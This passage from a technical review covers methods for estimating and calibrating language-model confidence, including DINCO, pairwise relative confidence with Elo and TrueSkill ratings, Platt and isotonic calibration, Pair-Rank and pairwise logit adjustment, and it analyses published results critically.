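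Another test, also with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, checked whether more sampling could replace scoring the rivals. DINCO takes 32% more computation than ten-sample self-consistency, because each rival needs its own confidence score. Self-consistency with 100 samples takes 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO, but it did hardly better than with ten samples and still worse than DINCO, because more samples can't correct a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

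DINCO also reduces saturation. If you pick two questions at random, their confidence scores differ 67% of the time with P(True), 83% with 100-sample self-consistency and 99.8% with DINCO. Fewer ties make it easier to choose a cut-off for accepting answers. Adding random noise would also separate the scores, though, so the higher figure counts as an improvement only because DINCO also has a better AUROC.

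### When a service returns only text

Without token probabilities, DINCO relies on percentages the model states and a list of rivals it is prompted to write. On GPT-4.1, DINCO had a better ECE than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220). But its AUROC was 0.605, below self-consistency's 0.750 and even below plain P(True)'s. DINCO and self-consistency had almost equal Brier scores, at 0.251 and 0.252, so DINCO's worse ranking roughly cancelled its gain in calibration.

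Stated confidence can be extreme. On a SimpleQA question about how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered two. Judging ten different lengths separately, it gave 100% confidence to eight and 80% to the other two. The correct answer, three years, was among the eight. DINCO's division sensibly cut the confidence in "two years" to 10%.

The totals can't have been about equally high on every question, though, because averaging would then have left self-consistency's ranking nearly intact. They must have varied a lot for reasons that had little to do with correctness. The use of percentages probably isn't the whole problem, because DINCO with stated percentages reached an AUROC of 0.857 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where beam search supplied the rivals.

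Self-consistency is the better choice for ranking GPT-4.1's answers when only text is available, because rescaling could correct self-consistency's calibration but not DINCO's ranking.

### Showing the rivals together

DINCO puts each rival in its own prompt. Showing several candidates in one prompt takes less compute. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* did this by listing five of the model's samples before measuring P(True) for one of them. Listing the samples helped on all the short-answer tasks (trivia, arithmetic and filling in a missing word), but less on long answers such as programs. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the best Brier scores came from combining the five samples with twenty worked examples in the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%.

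It is unclear how much of that gain came from considering rivals. The five samples could include repeats, so the model could also see how often each answer appeared, which is the information self-consistency uses. Showing five different answers once each would have separated the two explanations.

Top-*K* prompting, which asks the model for several guesses, improved calibration on most of the question sets Tian and colleagues tested. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used it with ten guesses, its ECE was lower than that of P(True) with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and all three Qwen3 models.

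They argue that a joint prompt hides the inconsistency that DINCO relies on. A model that writes all the probabilities in one reply can make them add up to 100% even if it has no idea which answer is right. Given Kang's possible birth years together, it might write 50% for 1980, 30% for 1990 and 20% for 1975, even though it would have given each year 60% if asked about it separately.

The version of DINCO without token probabilities allows a fairly direct comparison, because it takes its rivals from the same ten-guess prompt, discards the probabilities and scores each answer separately. With division only, ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini. Scoring the answers separately and then dividing therefore brought confidence closer to the right level but didn't improve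 the ranking overall.

### Options that include the right answer

Calibration improves much more when the model is given the rivals along with the right answer. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first without options and then with the correct answer and three distractors (wrong answers written by GPT-4o mini) in random order. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

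Chhikara concludes that answer choices improve calibration. But GPT-4o's accuracy also doubled, and higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence doesn't change. The last two columns of the table show the sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Model | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, options | ECE, free | ECE, options | Implied confidence, free | Implied confidence, options |
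|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 86% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 85% | 82% |

Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 percentage points, while implied confidence fell by at most 6. The conversion to implied confidence is rough, partly because some models declined many of the free-answer questions. Still, nearly all the improvement in ECE seems to come from higher accuracy, since confidence stayed around 80%. GPT-4o ended up well calibrated because its accuracy (73%) happened to be close to its implied confidence (77%).

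In the same data, adding options sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened to GPT-4o on 137 questions, which made up 8% of the questions on which its result changed, the highest share of any model. Chhikara takes this to mean that larger models are easier to distract. But GPT-4o had many more correct answers to lose, and measured by the share of correct answers lost, the larger models were harder to distract. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each lost about 9%, while the four smaller models lost 28% to 30%.

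DINCO's gains over P(True) can't come from an easier task, because the model gives its answer before any rival appears and only its confidence can change afterward. The same is true when a model judges one of its own five samples.

### Separate scores in DINCO and Q-DAPS

Scoring each candidate separately did badly in Q-DAPS, where Llama 3.3 70B often gave most candidates the lowest possible score. Q-DAPS measures how evenly plausibility is spread, so it needs scores that differ within a list. DINCO depends on separate scoring, but it uses the total of the scores, which can be informative even if they are all the same.

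Suppose a model gives 95% to Thomas Jefferson as the third US president, and consider two sets of scores for three rivals:

| Scores for the three rivals | Spread among rivals (entropy) | Total with Jefferson | Corrected confidence in Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 1 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 95% each | 1 | 3.80 | 25% |

Entropy is the same in both rows, but DINCO leaves confidence unchanged in the first and cuts it sharply in the second. However, DINCO needs totals that differ between questions, because if a model accepted every rival to every question, all its answers would get the same low confidence.

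DINCO's prompts also differ from those of Q-DAPS in that they leave out the correct answer, so a rejection can't simply mean that a candidate failed to match it.

### Where the assumptions fail

Dividing by the total assumes that only one answer can be right. In the earlier question about skiing at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a model could correctly give 95% to each of four events. If the weighting model treated them as contradictory, the total would be 3.8 and confidence in each correct answer would drop to 25%. The contradiction weight should prevent this, but "alpine skiing" and "freestyle skiing" look like rivals if the question seems to have only one answer. Most questions in TriviaQA and SimpleQA have a single answer, so the published results hardly test for this problem.

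The derivation also requires a complete list of rivals, but DINCO normally uses five. If a model would accept any of twenty birth years at 60%, dividing by the total for all twenty would reduce each one to 5%. With only the main answer and five rivals, the total is 3.6, and each is reduced only to 17%. In the question about the Mufti, using five of the nine rivals would have left the wrong answer at about 17% instead of 10%. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only between questions with similar numbers of rivals, and questions about years or quantities have many more possible answers than questions about continents.

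Suggestibility may also affect some answers more than others. Appearing in a prompt might raise confidence in a famous name more than in an obscure one, and a single *β* would then leave confidence in the famous name too high. Even a uniform effect can distort the correction, because confidence can't exceed 100%. If the underlying confidences were 80% and 20% and suggestibility doubled them, the model would report 100% and 40% rather than 160% and 40%. Dividing by the total, 1.4, would then give the first answer a confidence of 71% instead of 80%. This could be one reason division alone sometimes lowers confidence too far.

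None of this corrects a wrong answer that the model scores high while scoring its rivals low. Suppose it assigns 95% to John Adams as the third US president and almost nothing to Thomas Jefferson, the correct answer, or to anyone else. The scores then add up to about 1, so dividing by their total barely changes the 95%. If every sampled answer is also Adams, self-consistency is 100%, and DINCO's confidence in Adams is about 97%.

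## Ranking answers to different questions by relative confidence

The comparisons described so far are between answers to the same question. A model can also compare its answers to two different questions and pick the one it is more confident is correct. For instance, it might be more confident that Thomas Jefferson was the third US president than that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980. Enough of these comparisons produce a ranking of a whole batch of answers.

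In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) call ranking answers in this way relative confidence estimation. They tried it because a model may have learned little about what separates 85% confidence from 90%, while judging whether it is more confident in one answer than another is simpler. They also wanted to avoid the saturation seen in earlier work, where GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions across 12 datasets.

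### From preferences to scores

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in the batch.
2. Each question meets up to 15 others, chosen at random. The prompt shows both questions with the model's answers and asks which one it is more confident of having answered correctly.
3. A rating method turns these preferences into one score per question.
4. Rescaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, with the rest in proportion between them.

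A batch of 250 questions takes 3,750 comparisons, instead of the 31,125 needed to compare every pair. But when only some pairs are compared, some questions happen to be paired with others that are easier to beat. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which counting wins did about as well as a Bradley-Terry fit when the judges had compared every pair, but slightly worse when they had compared only some.

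Besides Bradley-Terry, Shrivastava and colleagues tried two rating methods from competitive games. Elo, which comes from chess, starts all questions at the same rating and adjusts two ratings after each comparison. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formulas, which for a single game are

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

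*R_i* and *R_j* are the two ratings, *E_i* is the expected result for *i*, *S_i* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change in rating. If one question is rated 1200 and another 1000, the first should win 76% of the time. If the model picks the second, that question gains 0.76 × *K* points and the first loses the same number. With *K* = 32, a value that US chess once used, the ratings become 1176 and 1024.

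The equation in the text of *Language Models Prefer What They Know* has the wrong sign in the exponent, which would give the question rated 1200 only a 24% chance of winning. A higher-rated question would then gain more points for beating a lower-rated one than the lower-rated one would gain for an upset. The paper's pseudocode has the correct sign, so the mistake probably didn't affect the results.

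The published settings are also odd in using 400 both as the divisor in the exponent and as *K*, whereas Glickman and Doan's examples of *K* run from about 13 to 80. With *K* = 400, the upset above changes the ratings from 1200 and 1000 to 896 and 1304, so one surprising preference turns a 200-point lead into a 408-point deficit. The final ratings must therefore depend a good deal on which comparisons the program processed last.

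Elo's expected result is the Bradley-Terry formula with a strength of 10 to the power *R*/400, where *R* is the Elo rating. The two formulas differ only in scale, though Shrivastava and colleagues describe them as different estimates of the chance of winning. The methods do differ in how they fit the ratings, because Bradley-Terry uses all the comparisons at once.

TrueSkill also updates scores after each comparison, but it tracks the uncertainty in each score. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (*TrueSkill*) developed it at Microsoft to match players in online games. Each player's skill is represented by a bell curve with an initial mean of 25 and standard deviation of 8.3. If draws are impossible, a first win between two newcomers moves their means to about 29.2 and 20.8 and narrows both standard deviations to about 7.2. Later results move the means less because the standard deviations are smaller.

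### The test on 14 sets of questions

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice datasets, covering science, law, social science and common sense. Their main measure was selective-classification AUC. It assumes that the model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. If *A*(*c*) is the accuracy on the fraction *c* of answers with the highest confidence, then

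$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

If seven of ten answers are right and all ten have the same confidence, accuracy averages 70% however many the model keeps, so the AUC is 0.70. Ranking all seven right answers first gives an AUC of 0.94, the highest possible for these answers. Unlike AUROC, AUC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it is safest for comparing scores on the same set of answers.

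The table gives averages over the 14 datasets. "Direct" is stated confidence, and "relative" is the TrueSkill version. Self-consistency here samples 15 answers, each with a stated confidence, and combines them into one answer and one score.

| Model | AUC, direct | AUC, self-consistency | AUC, relative | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
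| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report that relative confidence improves AUC by an average of 3.5 points over direct scores and 1.7 over self-consistency, using the best rating method for each model. Choosing the method after seeing the results barely inflates these averages, since TrueSkill alone gives gains of 3.5 and 1.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model on which self-consistency did better, by 0.1 points.

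Relative confidence has a convincing advantage over direct scores, because it appears for every model and on both measures. Its advantage over self-consistency is unconvincing because its higher average AUROC depends on Llama. Self-consistency had the higher AUROC for three of the five models, and it leads by about half a point on average when Llama is excluded.

Differences in accuracy may explain why the two measures disagree. The hybrid method can select a different answer from the model's direct one, so the AUCs are based on slightly different sets of answers. Llama's AUROC rose by 0.20 from direct scores to self-consistency, but its AUC rose by only 0.012, which suggests that the sampled answers were less accurate.

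Relative confidence did best on science questions, while self-consistency tended to do better on common-sense questions. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, relative confidence did worse than self-consistency for four of the five models, and worse than even direct scores for GPT-4 and Gemini. A widely held false belief can look like a safe answer, and comparing it with an answer to another question doesn't reveal that it is false.

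### Hidden answers and extra comparisons

Relative confidence depends on both the answers and the questions. When Shrivastava and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answers and had it pick the harder question instead, AUC with Elo ratings fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Direct confidence scores, which GPT-4o gives along with an answer, reached 84.0%. Much of the ranking therefore seems to come from recognising hard questions, though the new prompt was also worded differently. Having GPT-4o explain each choice didn't help (86.8%), and it sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

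More comparisons helped up to a point. These are the gains in AUC over self-consistency with the same number of model calls per question:

| Calls per question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 15 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

GPT-4o gained nothing more after ten calls.

### Newer models and free answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the full procedure on the leading models of late 2026, or on free answers. The closest study is by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, who tested GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on six datasets, including TriviaQA without answer options. Their prompt shows two questions, and the model picks the one it is more confident about before answering both. For pairs with one right and one wrong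 answer, they counted how often the model had picked the question it got right. That share is comparable to an AUROC, so the table sets it beside the AUROC of stated confidence for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Choice between two questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
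| MMLU-Pro (expert multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MetaMedQA (clinical cases) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Choosing between questions worked better on four of the six datasets, but the gain on free-answer trivia was only 0.03. Results were again poor on TruthfulQA, where the choices were slightly worse than chance. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different prompts and the model chose before it had written any answers. Combining many choices into a rating might also have improved the results in the second column. The model picked the first question 55% of the time, so order bias was small.

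Steyvers and colleagues then trained the models on each task. Training GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions to 0.83. Training it to compare questions raised the AUROC from comparisons to 0.81, so comparing no longer had an advantage. Neither kind of training reliably improved the other skill, so a model that compares questions well won't necessarily state its confidence well.

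Direct scores may also be better in newer models than in the five that Shrivastava and colleagues tested. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence on 99 TriviaQA questions and found an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model. The DeepSeek model made only about nine mistakes, so its AUROC is imprecise. These questions were also easier than many in the earlier test. Still, where direct scores rank answers this well, comparisons can improve the ranking only a little.

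### A contrary result from record matching

In one test, pairwise comparisons did clearly worse than direct confidence ratings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, scored proposed matches between records in two ways. In the direct method, the model that checked a match also output a confidence level. In the pairwise method, a model compared two proposed matches at a time and chose the more plausible one, and 15 rounds of comparisons produced a Bradley-Terry rating for each match.

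They set each cut-off so that a fixed share of the accepted matches was right (the precision), and measured the share of all true matches accepted (the recall):

| Precision | Recall, pairwise sorting | Recall, direct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 3.1% |

However, GPT-5.2 gave the direct scores, using high reasoning effort, while the smaller GPT-5 mini made the comparisons. The result is good evidence that a weak model's comparisons are no substitute for a strong model's own score, but it doesn't show which method is better when the same model does both. Lermen and colleagues found that pairwise sorting gave large gains on another matching task, but there it replaced a measure of text similarity, not a model's stated confidence.

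### Why a rescaled rank is not a probability

Rescaling gives the highest-rated answer a score of 1 and the lowest-rated a score of 0, however accurate the answers are, so the scores should not be read as probabilities. For example, ratings of 1300, 1100, 900 and 700 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether all four answers are right or all four are wrong.

Like Bradley-Terry shares, the scores depend on which questions are compared. If a fifth, much easier question is added with a rating of 1700 and the other ratings stay the same, the answer that had a score of 1 drops to 0.6. Shrivastava and colleagues describe relative confidences as "more calibrated" than direct ones, but they report no ECE or other measure of calibration, so their results support only the ranking. Using the scores as probabilities would require fitting them to outcomes on questions with known answers.

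*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests whether weaker models are more overconfident, using programming questions in 37 languages. One of its measures subtracts a model's accuracy from its average rescaled Elo or TrueSkill score, which can be misleading. Elo only moves points from one question to another, so the average rating never changes, and the average rescaled score will be near 0.5 if the ratings are spread about evenly around the average. A model with 30% accuracy then looks overconfident by 20 points and one with 80% accuracy looks underconfident by 30, even if neither model's scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper reports this pattern, with the strongest models appearing underconfident on the relative scores. Its evidence from stated confidence doesn't have this flaw.

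### Choosing which answers to check

A ranking is enough when the decision depends only on how the answers in a batch compare, as when an editor has time to check only 20 of 100 answers. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) similarly uses Elo ratings for yes-or-no classification. The ratings rank the cases, and the user can then move the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

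The ranking can't show how many answers need checking, because a batch with three errors and a batch with sixty get the same range of scores. Checking a random sample of the answers would help estimate the number of errors. The method also doesn't suit questions that arrive one at a time, unless the user keeps a fixed set of earlier questions to compare each new one with.

Comparisons are most likely to be worth the extra model calls where direct scores leave ties. Suppose that a model assigns a confidence of 60% or less to ten of the 100 answers, 90% to fifty and 95% to forty. If the editor checks twenty answers, the ten with the lowest scores are included automatically, and the other ten must come from the fifty tied at 90%. Only those fifty need comparing, which takes 750 calls at 15 comparisons each, instead of 1,500 for all 100.

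## Turning combined scores into probabilities of being correct

A ranking can put the best candidate first without showing whether any candidate on the list is right. To report a probability, a system must also estimate how often such lists contain the right answer.

### Leaving room for an unlisted answer

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, three candidates had shares of 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. Suppose that lists of this kind contain the right answer 60% of the time and that only one answer can be right. Then

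$$P(i \text{ is right}) = P(\text{list has the right answer}) \times P(i \text{ is right} \mid \text{list has the right answer})$$

The first candidate gets 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.35, the others get 0.15 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 goes to answers that aren't on the list.

This calculation assumes that the shares are calibrated whenever the list contains the right answer, so that candidates with a 58% share are right on 58% of such lists. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't ensure this, because the shares reflect how consistently the model preferred one candidate to another. If candidates with that share were right on 80% of such lists, the first candidate should get a probability of 0.48. Checking the calibration requires questions with known answers, limited to those where the list contains the right answer.

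The 60% should also vary by question. A list of possible third US presidents almost certainly includes Jefferson, while a list of possible birth years for an obscure actor may well omit the correct year. Using the same average for both would make confidence too low for the first question and too high for the second. A better estimate would use information available without knowing the correct answer, such as how many different answers the model gives when sampled repeatedly.

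Another way to do the same calculation is to add "none of these" as a fourth candidate. The three strengths in the example were 3.5, 1.5 and 1. If "none of these" has a strength of 4, the total is 10 and the first candidate again gets a probability of 0.35. Researchers can choose the strength of "none of these" using questions whose answers they know.

Letting the model judge "none of these" is riskier, because it has to reject every candidate rather than find the best one. Kadavath and colleagues found that this option made both accuracy and calibration worse. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with questions about cause and effect, where models can fail to choose a "none" option when it is correct. Four models chose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct edge" (neither directly causes the other) for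 each pair of variables. On the largest set of variables, they wrongly chose a causal direction for between 13% and 91% of the pairs with no direct edge, with Llama 3.3 70B at 91%.

### This answer or this question

The chance that a particular answer is right can differ from the model's success rate on the question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for matching confidence to the first and "capability calibration" for matching it to the second.

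Suppose a model is asked who the third US president was, and it answers Jefferson 70% of the time and Adams 30%. Its success rate on the question is 70%, but that is a very poor estimate of the chance that Adams is right when the model gives that answer. An ideal score would be 100% for Jefferson and 0% for Adams.

The two targets also give different Brier scores. If the success rate is 70%, stating 70% every time gives a perfect score of 0 against that rate but an expected score of 0.21 against single answers, as in the earlier example of honest reporting.

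Yang, Wu and colleagues estimated success rates by sampling 100 answers to each question. On TriviaQA questions where one sampled answer from Olmo 3 7B was wrong, the model's success rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence of how often the model can answer a question correctly.

Success rates are useful before the model answers, for example in deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model. A reader, however, needs the probability that a particular answer is right. For that purpose, the labels should record whether each answer was right, and at least some of the inputs must differ between candidates. For example, pairwise strengths can help distinguish Jefferson from Adams, while the question's difficulty is the same for both.

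### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

Post-hoc calibration converts a model's scores into probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong. It doesn't change the model. The S-shaped curve of Platt scaling has two settings:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here *p* is the original score and *p′* is the converted one. The setting *a* makes scores more or less extreme, and *b* moves them all up or down. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, 60% becomes 31%, 90% becomes 52% and 99% becomes 79%.

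Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It requires only that a higher score never converts to a lower probability. Suppose there are ten labelled answers at each of four confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Converted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

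Accuracy is lower at 80% confidence than at 70%, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, 9 out of 20. The method's flexibility means it needs more labeled answers. Even with 100 answers at one confidence level, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can move a wrong answer below a right one that started with a lower score. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give answers with different scores the same probability.

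Yang, Wu and colleagues tested isotonic regression on TriviaQA and a checked version of SimpleQA. They showed three open models only the question and obtained each model's confidence that it could answer correctly, both as a stated probability and as the token probability of "yes", which they also call P(True). These are the Brier scores against the models' actual success rates:

| Model and source | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after |
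|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, stated | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.274 | 0.014 |
| Olmo 3 7B, P(True) | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.601 | 0.028 |
| gpt-oss-20b, stated | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b, P(True) | 0.244 | 0.142 | 0.600 | 0.024 |

The improvement on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because stated confidence and P(True) ended up with nearly the same score for each model. This is consistent with the conversion mostly assigning a low probability to almost every question. On TriviaQA, the choice of source still mattered after conversion, and for gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence scored much better than P(True).

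### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the labels also carry over into the conversion. Researchers often label free-form answers by exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if its wording is on a list. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) fitted Platt and isotonic conversions to such labels in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, then had people check 141 held-out answers. Exact matching had rejected 42% of the correct ones.

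The chosen conversions had a Brier score 0.239 better than the original stated confidence when scored against exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse when scored against human labels. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the conversions would lose 57 correct answers per 100 and block only 8 more wrong ones.

For example, isotonic regression lowered the stated confidence of one correct answer from 100% to 72%. If the answer is mislabelled as wrong, this reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.52, so the conversion appears to help. With the correct label, the conversion increases the squared error from 0 to 0.08.

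The effect was much smaller on a second set of questions, where the conversion was worse by 0.017 and the uncertainty range included zero. The usual damage may therefore be smaller than the first result suggests. Feng and colleagues also built a grader that accepts answers matching the list and checks the rest against retrieved evidence. It made fewer errors overall than the eight graders they compared it with, mainly because it rejected fewer correct answers.

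### An illustrative combined model

Logistic regression extends Platt scaling to several inputs. The following model is an illustration, not a published method. For the leading candidate, let *c* be its stated confidence, *g* the logarithm of its Bradley-Terry strength divided by that of its closest rival, and *f* its self-consistency:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b_2\,g + b_3\,f$$

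Labelled answers determine the four weights. Suppose the weights are −2.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.5. If the leading candidate has a stated confidence of 90%, strengths of 3.5 against 1.5, and a self-consistency of 60%, the sum is −2.5 + 0.88 + 0.51 + 1.5 = 0.39, which converts to a 60% probability of being correct. With a self-consistency of 100%, the probability would be 80%.

This model needs no separate estimate of how often the list contains the right answer. When the right answer is missing, the leading candidate counts as wrong in the training data, so the fitted weights already account for these cases.

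Researchers could test whether the pairwise comparisons help by refitting the model without *g* and comparing both versions on new questions. They could test the other two inputs the same way. All the answers to one question should go in either the fitting set or the test set, or the model could benefit from having seen the question before. Researchers should also choose between versions using questions that are in neither the fitting set nor the final test set.

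The test should also account for the number of model calls. Comparing each pair of three candidates in both orders takes six calls, which could instead be used to generate six more samples. If self-consistency with those extra samples works as well, the comparisons aren't worth making.

ECE alone isn't enough to compare confidence scores, because giving all answers nearly the same score can bring it close to zero, as *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) notes. On 842 shared questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 versus 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 versus 0.147).

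*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an ablation of a system that extracts information from documents. Of the signals tested, agreement between separate model calls brought the largest single improvement. The final conversion to probabilities cut ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 but left AUROC almost unchanged, so it improved calibration, while the ability to separate correct from incorrect extractions came almost entirely from the signals.

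### Pair-Rank

An early method for combining rankings with repeated samples is Pair-Rank, which Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, designed for models that return only text. It prompts a model several times for its best few guesses in order. Each reply then counts as a set of pairwise results, in which a guess beats every guess below it and every answer missing from that reply. Pair-Rank finds the probabilities that best fit these results, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

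$$\min_P \; -\sum_{i}\sum_{u,v} \mathbb{1}[u \succ_i v]\,\log\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}, \qquad \sum_u P(u) = 1$$

The inner sum covers every pair in which reply *i* places *u* above *v*. The answer with the highest probability becomes the final answer.

Counting lower-ranked guesses can change which answer scores highest. Suppose three replies list Adams, Jefferson and Monroe in that order, and two list Jefferson, Monroe and Adams. Self-consistency based on first guesses gives Adams 60%. Pair-Rank gives Jefferson 51%, Adams 38% and Monroe 11%, because Jefferson ranks above Monroe in every reply.

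Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 with five replies per question on six sets covering mathematics, law, dates, sport, strategy and business ethics:

| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 0.115 | 0.669 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 |

The paper gives 0.148 for the second ECE, but its six separate results average 0.115. Pair-Rank improved calibration without labelled answers, but it hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was much lower than self-consistency's on sport, strategy and ethics, but higher on mathematics and dates. The comparison doesn't include accuracy.

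Like Bradley-Terry shares, Pair-Rank's probabilities don't account for the chance that the correct answer is unlisted. This matters more for open-domain trivia than for questions with a few possible answers.

### Pairwise-Guided Logit Adjustment

*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines votes with confidence in a method called Pairwise-Guided Logit Adjustment. A model solves the same problem many times, and each solution gets a confidence *p*, usually from its token probabilities. The method compares these confidences rather than showing the model two answers side by side in a prompt.

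1. For answers *u* and *v*, compare every solution that reached *u* with every solution that reached *v*. Each comparison counts as 1 if the solution for *u* has the higher confidence, −1 if it has the lower, and 0 for a tie. The average is *Y_uv*.
2. Average *Y_uv* over all the rivals of *u*, giving more weight to rivals with more votes. The result, *a_u*, lies between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply the votes for *u*, written *n_u*, by the exponential of *a_u*, and divide by the total:

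$$P(u) = \frac{n_u\,e^{a_u}}{\sum_v n_v\,e^{a_v}}$$

Suppose three samples answer Adams and two answer Jefferson, and both Jefferson samples have higher confidence than any Adams sample. The adjusted votes are 3*e*⁻¹ = 1.10 for Adams and 2*e* = 5.44 for Jefferson. Jefferson's share of the vote rises from 40% to 83%.

The size of the confidence gaps doesn't affect the share, which would be 83% even if the gaps were tiny. That makes it hard to treat the share as a probability without checking it against labelled answers. However, the adjustment can overturn a lead in votes only if the lead is smaller than about 7.4 to 1 (*e*²).

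The method raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average over ordinary voting, across 33 combinations of models and tests. Most of the tests were mathematics or programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 63.2% to as much as 65.0% when the method adjusted its simple vote counts. Hua and colleagues measured calibration only for three mathematics models, and these are their averages over three sets of problems:

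| Model | Accuracy, votes | Accuracy, adjusted | ECE, votes | ECE, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 1.8B | 17.9% | 20.5% | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | 29.4% | 33.1% | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| DeepSeek-Math-RL 7B | 33.1% | 33.8% | 0.093 | 0.090 |

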